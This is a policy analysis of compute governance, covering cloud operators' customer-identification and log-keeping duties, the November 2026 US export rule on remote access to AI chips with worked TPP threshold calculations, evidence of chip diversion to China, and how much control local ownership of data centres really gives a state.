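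California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to ask about its business purpose. They would have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53 later revived some of the bill's duties for developers but not those for cluster operators.

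The EU's AI Act also puts its duties mainly on those who develop, supply and use AI systems. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A developer that rents its chips can protect that infrastructure only through its contract with the operator. The Act therefore affects some operators indirectly, but only when a very large customer negotiates the right terms.

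The invented start-up is far too small for these rules to apply. If it trained on all 64 chips for 30 days at 34% of full speed, it would use about $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly 1/180 of the EU threshold and 1/1,800 of California's. The AI Act's rules on labelling synthetic speech apply regardless of size, but they cover the companies that supply and use the speech system, not the operator of the chips.

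### A fraud on sublet chips

Suppose the final customer is a newly registered marketing company that uses the start-up's model to phone pensioners in the cloned voices of their relatives and ask for money. Twenty days after the first calls, a bank traces the audio to an internet address belonging to the cloud operator.

The operator replies that its customer is the reseller and that it has never heard of the start-up. The reseller points to the start-up, which signed terms forbidding fraud. The start-up says it only provides a speech tool, and it names the marketing company, whose director has disappeared. The financing vehicle says it only owns the chips, and the building owner says it has no access to them. All of them may be telling the truth. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) connects this pattern to what earlier writers called the problem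 of "many hands", in which so many parties contribute that blame shifts from one to the next or disappears.

Time makes the problem worse. If the bank discovers the fraud after $D$ days, each company takes $r$ days to name the next one, and the investigator must go through $k$ companies before reaching the one with the evidence, that company must keep its logs for at least

$$L = D + k\,r$$

days. Here the investigator has to go through the operator and the reseller to reach the start-up. If each takes a week, the investigator arrives on day 34. A start-up that deletes its logs after 30 days no longer has the evidence about the first calls.

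The operator could stop the fraud on day 20 by closing the reseller's account, but this would also cut off the reseller's 29 other customers. Few operators would do that on one bank's word, so the calls continue for another two weeks.

A duty to **pass on terms** would speed up the response. Each contract in the chain would require the company to forward a notice of suspected harm within a day, preserve its records at once, and include the same clause in any sublease. The notice would reach the reseller on day 21 and the start-up on day 22, eight days before the earliest logs disappear. The start-up could then close the marketing company's account without affecting its other 399 customers.

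Suppose instead that the bank notices only on day 40. A fast notice would still arrive too late, so each company in the chain also needs a duty to **keep logs**. With 90 days of records, an investigator could follow the trail even if every company took a week to answer. The operator would only need to log which chips the reseller had, the reseller would log which customer had them, and the start-up would log which account requested each recording and when. None of them would have to keep the actual recordings.

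Both duties fail if the reseller ignores its messages. A regulator could therefore require the companies in the chain to name one accountable operator, with a contact who must respond within a day and a current list of every company that sublets the chips. The cloud operator is the natural choice because it controls the machines. If the start-up had not acted by day 23, the operator could isolate its 64 chips and leave the reseller's other customers running. Lenders that replaced the operator after a default would have to name a new one immediately.

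The accountable operator should be liable for failing to answer or act, but not automatically for the money the pensioners lost. If it had to pay for every fraud by a customer's customer, it would probably stop renting to resellers and start-ups. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The three duties would help most with stopping the calls, and the logs would also help the bank find and warn other people who had received them. Victims would still need to find someone who could afford to compensate them, so companies in the chain that sell cloned voices might also have to carry insurance. To prevent the fraud, the start-up would have had to check the marketing company before giving it access, because no one further up the chain would have known that the company existed.

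### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and private policing

Records that help an investigator can also help a government spy on people. In 2022, US authorities used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts, according to figures that Heim and colleagues cite. The privacy objection is strongest against rules like the January 2024 proposal, which would have collected data from every cloud customer. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls. That would protect most individuals but also exempt the 64 chips in the fraud. A reasonable compromise is for providers to hold minimal logs on small customers and release them only on a legal demand, with checks on purpose and ownership reserved for large customers.

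Cross-border reporting also raises privacy concerns, since the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a US provider with a customer in an allied country could report to that country's government instead of the US government.

Trade secrets need different protection, because an operator that competes with its customer, as SpaceX does with Anthropic, has a reason to pry. Nvidia's reported demand for neoclouds' customer lists raises a similar worry. One remedy is confidential computing, which uses a protected area of the chip to let a customer prove a single fact, such as that it did not use a certain dataset, without revealing its code. The H100 has the necessary hardware, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested these proofs in commercial use. Until they work, a large customer could send its declaration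 to the regulator or an independent auditor, and the operator would supply only chip counts and hours.

When an operator has invested in a developer, both may profit from hiding a training run. Heim and colleagues want outside inspection, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for operators. Anyone relying on an operator's reports about its own AI laboratory should insist on at least outside inspection.

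Identity programmes cost small providers the largest share of their revenue. Suppose a programme costs $200,000 a year regardless of the provider's size, and chips rent for $2.35 an hour. A neocloud with 1,000 chips rented continuously would spend 1% of its roughly $20.6 million revenue on the programme, while one with 50 chips would spend 19% of its roughly $1 million. Exempting small firms would remove this burden, but smugglers have often used small intermediaries. Letting a reseller use its operator's programme, as BIS proposed, is cheaper, but the reseller may not want to reveal its customers' names to a company that could undercut it. A shared checking service owned by neither company would avoid this problem.

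Another objection is that private firms should not act as police. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, already describes data centres and their customers and suppliers as being on the "front lines" of national security law. These firms have little training for this work, and because they are not fined for refusing a legitimate customer, they tend towards blanket bans like those some of Nvidia's sellers reportedly imposed.

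Under the January 2024 proposal, providers also could not protect themselves by not asking questions, because it defined "knowledge" to include deliberately avoiding the facts, much as existing export rules do. Several commenters doubted that checks would work, because skilled criminals would get around them, and others expected foreign customers to move to non-US providers. Both are likely to happen to some extent. But a false identity takes effort to maintain and leaves traces that an investigator can use later, so checks can help even when they fail to keep a criminal out.

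US law on child sexual abuse material offers a sensible model for limiting the operator's role. Online providers must report material they know about, but they do not have to search for it. A compute rule could similarly require operators to report what their ordinary records reveal, and leave searches of code and data to authorities with a warrant. In an emergency, an operator should be able to suspend a customer on its own authority, but only for a few days unless a regulator or court confirms the decision. The customer should get written reasons and a quick appeal, because a start-up that is wrongly cut off from its chips may not survive a long delay.

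## Meeting export conditions on rented compute

The strictest checks on cloud customers now come from US export law, and they apply to companies that may have no office or staff in the United States. A government with leverage over chip supply can easily set conditions before a sale, but it needs more legal rules to control who uses the chips two years later in a building its inspectors may never enter.

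US export rules apply to advanced AI chips wherever they are, and they regulate a change of user as a transfer even if the chip never moves. An operator that ignores these rules can lose access to later shipments. This threat is effective because the operator will want the next generation of chips and few firms can supply them.

### From destination to end use

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls a year later. At first, whether an exporter needed a licence depended mainly on where the chip was going. Because Chinese companies could buy through subsidiaries abroad, BIS later required a licence whenever the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Neither test covered a Malaysian company that bought chips for itself and rented them to a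 Chinese company.

BIS had long treated such rentals as outside its rules. It advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed that advice in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The November 2026 rule narrows this exception with an end-use control, which depends on who will use an item and for what, not only on where it is shipped. The rule regulates the chip rather than the cloud service. If an operator in Johor reassigns access to 1,000 chips from a Malaysian bank to a Chinese AI laboratory, it has made a transfer under US law even though the chips have not moved.

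US policy had moved the other way in January, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Its conditions limited a product's shipments there to half of its US sales and required the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. Few chips may have arrived this way. Kok, Yew and Ng report in *Jensen Huang is back* (2026) that Nvidia stopped shipping its H200 to China despite holding some licences, and that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of the chips.

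### How US rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

US export law covers an Nvidia chip even if it travels from a factory in Taiwan to a server plant in Malaysia and a data centre in Thailand without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule applies to items made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. It covers almost every advanced chip because they depend on US design software or factory tools. BIS used the same method in December 2024 to control more foreign-made chip-making equipment.

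A foreign-made product is usually exempt from US export rules if controlled US parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for some destinations. The new end-use control has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster. If a Singapore company sells a prefabricated data centre for $100 million, including $9 million of US-origin AI chips, the 9% share would normally make the whole product exempt. Under the new control, the seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will serve a large Chinese customer.

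Even where BIS has jurisdiction over a foreign company, it may struggle to collect a fine. It can more easily put the company on the Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending it controlled items without a licence. A listing would do serious harm to an operator that has borrowed for ten years and must replace its chips twice in that time, but little to one planning to close in a year.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

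The Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office. It extended licence requirements for advanced chips worldwide and limited how much computing capacity many countries could import. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of closed AI models. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), most companies had until May 15 to comply.

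The country limits were set in total processing performance (TPP). Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP, could avoid the ordinary licence process. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the White House equated this figure to roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Data-centre companies that passed a security review could import more, and a company approved for a particular country received its own allocation there, separate from the country's. In its guidance, BIS said that the chips' owner should apply, even if other companies guarded the building or controlled the software.

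The US chip industry's trade association objected that the rule imposed quotas on mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them or how large the buyers' clusters were (SIA, 2025). Foreign governments objected too. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

Replacing the Diffusion Rule took eighteen months, during which companies had to guess which parts still mattered, since some parts restated older BIS guidance. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that need chips for manufacturing.

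The Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips to many countries with no record of diversion. The 2026 rule does not restrict most countries, but it requires operators everywhere to identify their customers' parent companies.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The new rule took effect the day it was published, before the public had commented. BIS calls this an interim final rule and can still amend it. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

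BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that gives a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. That list has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The BIS document refers to AI as "super intelligence", a term that a presidential order introduced.

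"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Direct access, access through a reseller and capacity spread over linked data centres all count. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole.

If a data centre starts giving that much access after the chips arrive, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must get a licence. A special-purpose vehicle with no staff could therefore need a licence for a customer it has never heard of. The lease should specify who will apply and require the operator to report any change of customer in advance.

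BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop, because it does not consider them the same kind of security threat. The exemption is hard to check because a company like ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, could use the same chips to rank videos and to train a language model. An operator that sees only chip counts and network traffic would have to rely largely on what ByteDance says it is running.

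A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. The exemption does not cover the end-use control, so Microsoft could receive chips in Johor, Malaysia, without a licence but would still need one to give a large Chinese customer access to them.

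BIS also tightened its rules for chip manufacturers and packagers. They must presume that certain advanced designs are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which exporting such chips requires a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to obtain AI chips from a foreign factory by describing them as something else.

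The main dates are:

| Date | Effect |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The licence duties begin |
| December 21, 2026 | Grace period ends for qualifying shipments already on their way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Services that began before publication need a licence to continue |

The 90 days before the February deadline help only data centres that were already serving covered customers. New sales needed a licence from the first day. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which is milder than a threat to prosecute. The mild wording may reflect BIS's own 2009 advice. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal can be contested.

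### Where the threshold falls

An H100's TPP is 15,832, so the number of H100s that reaches the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758$$

An operator can give covered customers access to up to 757 H100s without a licence. In practice, chips come eight to a server, so the limit is 94 servers.

Newer chips reach it much sooner. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, and the company's specifications give it 1,080 petaflops at 4-bit precision, or 1,080,000 trillion operations a second:

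$$1{,}080{,}000 \times 4 = 4{,}320{,}000 \text{ TPP}$$

Two racks are under the limit, but a third brings the total to almost 13 million. Counted individually, 200 of these chips total exactly 12 million. Nvidia also advertises 1,440 petaflops for the same rack, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation. TPP uses the speed without this shortcut.

Operators should not convert the limit into H100e, because H100e does not count 4-bit speed. A GB300 has nearly four times the TPP of an H100 but rates only about 2.5 H100e. Two hundred GB300s therefore reach the limit at only 500 H100e. An operator that took the limit to be 758 H100e and rented that much in GB300s would exceed the actual limit by about half.

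A single Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's next rack, may exceed the licensing threshold. Nvidia quotes two 4-bit speeds for it, 2,520 petaflops for training and 3,600 for inference. These give 10.1 million and 14.4 million TPP respectively, so a buyer needs Nvidia's official classification before deciding whether one rack requires a licence.

The limit is low compared with frontier training. Running for 90 days at 34% of full 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would perform about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk and a fiftieth of the $10^{26}$ threshold in some other laws. But BIS has said it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, and 758 H100s are plenty to run one. At the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 an hour per H100, they would bring an operator about $15.6 million a year. An ordinary neocloud could easily have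 a Chinese customer of that size.

It is not entirely clear whose use counts towards the total. BIS's introduction to the rule describes computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to access for companies in the plural. Until BIS clarifies this, a careful operator will add up the computing power that all its covered customers can use.

Suppose an operator has two linked sites in Malaysia. A Beijing company uses 450 H100s at one, and a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen uses 350 at the other. Each is well below the limit by itself, but together they use 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence or has to withdraw at least 43 chips. If it checked only the address on the Singapore customer's invoices, it would wrongly conclude that it was under the limit.

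### An operator's steps and the proof of each

The order matters, because an operator cannot add up a customer's capacity until it knows which chips and sites to count.

| Step | What the operator does | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the chips | Gets each model's export classification and TPP from the supplier | Classification letter, inventory by serial number |
| 2. Map the sites | Decides which data centres share work or data as one system | Dated network diagram, signed by an engineer |
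| 3. Trace the customers | Finds each customer's headquarters, ultimate parent and resale clients | Registry extracts, ownership chart, signed statement |
| 4. Add up access | Totals the TPP open to covered customers across linked sites | Allocation logs and the calculation |
| 5. Test the exemptions | Checks any claim that the work is a recommender system or that the consignee is a US company | Description of the work, usage data, monthly reports |
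| 6. License or limit | Applies to BIS, or reduces access below the threshold | Application and licence, or a log of the reduction |
| 7. Watch for changes | Repeats the earlier steps when an owner, reseller, site link or allocation changes | Dated reviews, with the reason for each decision |

The general customer checks that cloud companies adopt from banks will cover most of the third step. The companies will also need to find out where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, since a customer can be local in every other respect.

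The fourth step should cover how many chips customers are able to use, as well as how many they used last month. A customer using 600 of the 1,000 chips it is entitled to could exceed the export limit overnight. The simplest safeguard is a cap in the scheduling software, set below that limit, which only a compliance officer can raise. The cap's log is also good evidence because the software creates it automatically at the time.

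US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. A reseller may close before then, so the operator should keep its own copies of ownership documents. The operator also needs a contract that lets it reduce a customer's access while an application is pending. Otherwise it may have to choose between breaking US law and its contract with the customer.

### Evidence that chips reached China

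Diversion happens when chips end up in a country, or with a buyer, that the export rules forbid. By contrast, a Chinese company that rented chips from an independent Malaysian operator in 2025 was normally using a service that BIS had treated as outside its rules.

The largest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, based on the firm's model of where every AI chip is made and sent. This excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US limits. An H100 site has about 770 H100e per megawatt and OpenAI's newer mix of chips has about 890, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.2 to 1.3 million H100e. That is in the upper part of Epoch AI's range of 300,000 to 1.6 million for 2024 and 2025. The agreement is encouraging, but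 SemiAnalysis doesn't say what period its figure covers, so it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Three weeks later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presented supporting trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of this gap is innocent, because China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it is shipped to. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China counts it as an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The ratio is also large partly because Taiwan's direct shipments to China are small.

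The prices are better evidence. The category includes ordinary servers, which the United States does not control, but the shipments linked to Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much, and they count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. If each drew 10.2 kilowatts, like an eight-chip H100 server, they would use about 280 megawatts, less than a fifth of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. Newer servers draw more, and the estimate may cover several years, but most of it evidently rests on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to its subscribers. High prices also do not prove that the sales were illegal, since some of the servers could have contained chips that the United States allowed China to buy. Large-scale diversion is very likely on this evidence,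 but estimates of its size could be off by a factor of several.

Individual cases are even harder to judge from outside. US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China, and Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The new rule does not mention the company. Malaysia is conducting its own review of past shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs officers, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

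BIS has published no comparable figures for the five countries it singled out. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the lack of country-by-country evidence. Brazil is the strangest inclusion, since the trade figures SemiAnalysis emphasises are for Southeast Asia.

### What location checks and registers can confirm

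A location check can work by measuring delay. A server at a known place sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored in its hardware. If the answer comes back after time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so an answer within one millisecond means the chip is within 100 kilometres. Ordinary network delays make the calculated distance larger than the real one, so a slow answer shows very little about where the chip is.

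Chips now need a licence for both Singapore and Johor, so it matters less that the two places are hard to tell apart, although a licence for one does not cover the other.

A chip can fail to respond to a check even if nobody has moved it. If 1% of 100,000 chips are broken, switched off or disconnected that day, 1,000 will not respond. The operator should keep records of repairs, returns and scrapped parts, with serial numbers, so that an inspector can account for most of these chips without visiting the site.

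A chip register's entries are only as reliable as the last report, unless inspections or location checks support them. The register can still reveal a gap when two companies' records disagree.

| Question | Location check | Chip register | Operator's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chip roughly where it should be? | Yes, if it answers quickly | Only as last reported | Yes, with an inspection |
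| Who is responsible for it? | No | Yes | Yes, for its own site |
| Which customer can use it? | No | No | Yes |
| Where is that customer's parent? | No | No | If the operator checked |
| Is the customer over 12 million TPP? | No | No | At that operator |

Evidence about customers therefore comes almost entirely from operators, so BIS will depend on companies that lose revenue whenever they find a covered customer.

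### The security case

Chinese companies get roughly 30% of their AI computing power from data centres abroad, according to the advisory firm Hutong Research, whose estimate Kok and colleagues cite. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this capacity would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rule only stopped the growth, it would deny Chinese developers 1.8 million H100e, which is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

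BIS argues that capacity on this scale can train and run models for weapons design, cyber-espionage and military use. Chinese firms expect the loss to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the company's next Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. Domestic factories can't quickly fill the gap. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest chips. Start-ups like Moonshot AI may have to rent compute from larger rivals.

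Patel and colleagues think the United States gave up a better position. While Chinese laboratories rented chips abroad, American companies earned the profits, and the US government could observe the laboratories' work and cut off their access almost at once. China also had less reason to use its own chips. Patel and colleagues prefer something closer to the Diffusion Rule.

The argument that rented access can be cut off is a good one, since nobody can switch off a chip in Shanghai by closing an account. The argument that renting makes use easier to observe is less convincing. An independent operator in Malaysia learns little about what a customer's model is for, and it had no general duty to report even that to the US government. BIS could combine licensing with closer observation by granting licences on condition that operators report more about their customers' work. Case-by-case review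 allows this, but BIS has not yet shown how it will use that discretion.

The effect over several years is harder to predict. The rule gives Chinese firms another reason to invest in domestic chips, and it will constrain them less as those chips improve. It also doesn't stop Chinese companies from building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad, which Nanos and colleagues point out is legal. Congress could address this, and the House of Representatives has passed RASA, a bill on remote access. A statute would also be harder for a later administration to drop than a BIS rule, as the fate of the Diffusion Rule suggests.

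### The cost to cloud business

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. A licence could revive a delayed deal, so not all of this business is necessarily lost. The total would also be easier to interpret with the contracts' lengths. Meta's five-year contract with Nebius alone was worth $12 billion, so the total could represent one very large deal or dozens of modest ones.

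The rule cannot have caused all of the disruption. By November 13, three days before BIS released the text, bankers had held up about half of all financing for upcoming data centres in Malaysia (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Lenders were probably reacting to the smuggling investigations and to expectations of new controls. Nvidia's own 51% condition, described on November 9 in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), gave them another reason.

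Some later effects are easier to trace, such as bankers pausing a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At $40,000 a chip, the loan would buy about 12,000 chips of the GB200's class, with a combined TPP 40 times the permitted amount. The project would need a licence unless ByteDance used the chips for recommendations, and a lender cannot easily price the chance of getting that licence.

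Suppliers also held back shipments that might qualify for a licence or an exemption. Nvidia reportedly had Dell, Supermicro and other server makers suspend deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). A Thai hospital group with no Chinese customers could therefore wait as long as a neocloud with many. These delays should ease once BIS starts granting licences, if it has enough staff to do so quickly.

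### Enforcement and the countries affected

BIS now has to process licences for five more countries, read the monthly reports on US companies' chips, and investigate operators anywhere in the world that may have misjudged a customer. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Companies will also have many questions about linked sites and recommender systems. Yet the Commerce Department has been emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, as *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) observes. This approach is poorly suited to a rule whose success depends on thousands of calculations that only operators can make.

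BIS could ease the problem cheaply by publishing worked examples, as tax authorities do, and by prioritising questions that affect the most operators. It could also report how many licences it grants, how long approvals take and how many cases of diversion it finds. Without those numbers, a fall in reported smuggling could mean either that the rule works or that fewer people are looking for violations.

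The rule shifts part of the enforcement to other governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions and stricter chip licences among the possible consequences. A country that hosts data centres has to police US conditions or risk its own companies losing access to chips too.

Malaysia has among the most to lose in the region. Data centres have brought it nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 18, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the US rule, which they had about 90 days to do. The same day, he was still asking Washington what the licences would require and how the rule treated services to third parties, as The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged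 re-exports* (2026) reports.

China has objected more sharply. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). An operator with Chinese investors or suppliers could then face pressure from the U.S. and Chinese governments over the same customer.

By December 1 the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had accepted the US rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This almost reverses the rule's design, which exempts American firms from the destination licence and requires one for everyone else. A Japanese or Malaysian investor in Johor can have Anwar's full support and still need US permission before Nvidia will ship.

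## Testing whether local ownership gives local control

A Malaysian company can own a data centre in Johor and every chip in it, and still need a US licence to change who uses the chips. Governments that pay for "sovereign compute" usually hope to avoid this. Whether they succeed depends on which states have a legal claim over the site and who can stop it from working.

### Territory and nationality

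A jurisdictional hook is a legal basis on which a state can claim authority over a data centre. The most common is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens inside its borders. The other main one is nationality, which lets a state regulate its own companies abroad. If Microsoft runs a data centre in France, France has a claim because the building is on its territory, and the United States has one because Microsoft is an American company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that both the United States and China have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. A third government may have a claim if the data belongs to people in its country.

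These claims can conflict. If a US court orders Microsoft to disclose files that European privacy law protects, the company has to break one law or persuade one government to give way.

A state's claim to control compute has little value if the state cannot enforce it. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, argue that the state where the machines are located is best placed to enforce its rules, because laws that reach abroad are hard to enforce and other states may contest them. The host state certainly has the advantage in inspecting a building or seizing a server. It has less of an advantage in stopping a cloud service, because the operator's staff can often close an account from another continent, and the operator's home government can fine the company until they do.

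*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing, make decisions about it and carry them out. A government with only legal sovereignty could order a site to stay open but be unable to run it because nobody in the country has the administrator passwords.

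Most countries can't claim even territorial jurisdiction over large cloud providers' AI chips, because none of the chips are located there. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, of which only 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often the nationality hook applies. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They checked the results by hand, and searched Google and industry databases when Perplexity found nothing clear. When they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing and planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries.

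Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the study uses investment as a rough measure of compute:

| Operator | Projects | Value | AI projects | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company or body, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

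US companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects made up almost half of the total value, so on average they were worth about four times as much as the others.

The last row is a serious gap. If US companies operated none of the unidentified value, their share would be 48%, and if they operated all of it, their share would be

$$48\% + 36\% = 84\%$$

For AI projects, the same calculation gives a range of 56% to 81%. Richardson and colleagues point out that US companies accounted for about 75% of the value with a known operator. Applying that figure to the whole sample assumes that the unknown operators resemble the known ones, which is doubtful because Amazon and Microsoft publicise their foreign data centres. An unnamed operator is more likely to be a small local firm or not yet chosen.

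Even the wide range accounts for only one source of error. A search for "sovereign" projects can miss ordinary commercial data centres, and a dollar buys different amounts of compute in different countries. Some governments, including China's, disclose little. The data also predate OpenAI's programme of national data-centre partnerships, which began in May 2025.

The study's figure of about 53% for the share of value operated by foreign companies is too high. It is the sum of the US and Chinese shares, but most of the Chinese share comes from Chinese companies operating inside China. Counting those companies as domestic lowers the foreign share to 49% and raises the domestic share from 11% to 15%.

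Richardson and colleagues then combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States:

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76$$

By this estimate, the US government could have a legal claim over about 76% of global compute through territory or nationality. Using the upper bound of 84% would raise this to 93%. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, so it leaves out many smaller sites. US leverage through chips is wider still, since a US company designed the GPUs in every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify them.

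### Three kinds of withdrawal

The best-documented case of a company cutting off a state customer involves Microsoft and the Israeli military. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that a military surveillance agency was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud (summarized by Reuters in Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate and said its standard terms prohibit this kind of use (Microsoft, 2025).

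On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including the unit's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not see. Smith wrote that the company never opened the customer's files and relied on its own accounts, documents and messages.

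Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* relays the newspaper's findings that the Israeli military unit seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. The Israeli military did not respond to a request for comment, and Amazon did not comment.

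Microsoft acted under its terms of service, without relying on a government's jurisdiction. Many people will think it was right to do so, but the power to cut off an abusive customer also lets a company cut off a lawful one. The unit apparently avoided most of the damage only because it had seven weeks and an alternative to Microsoft.

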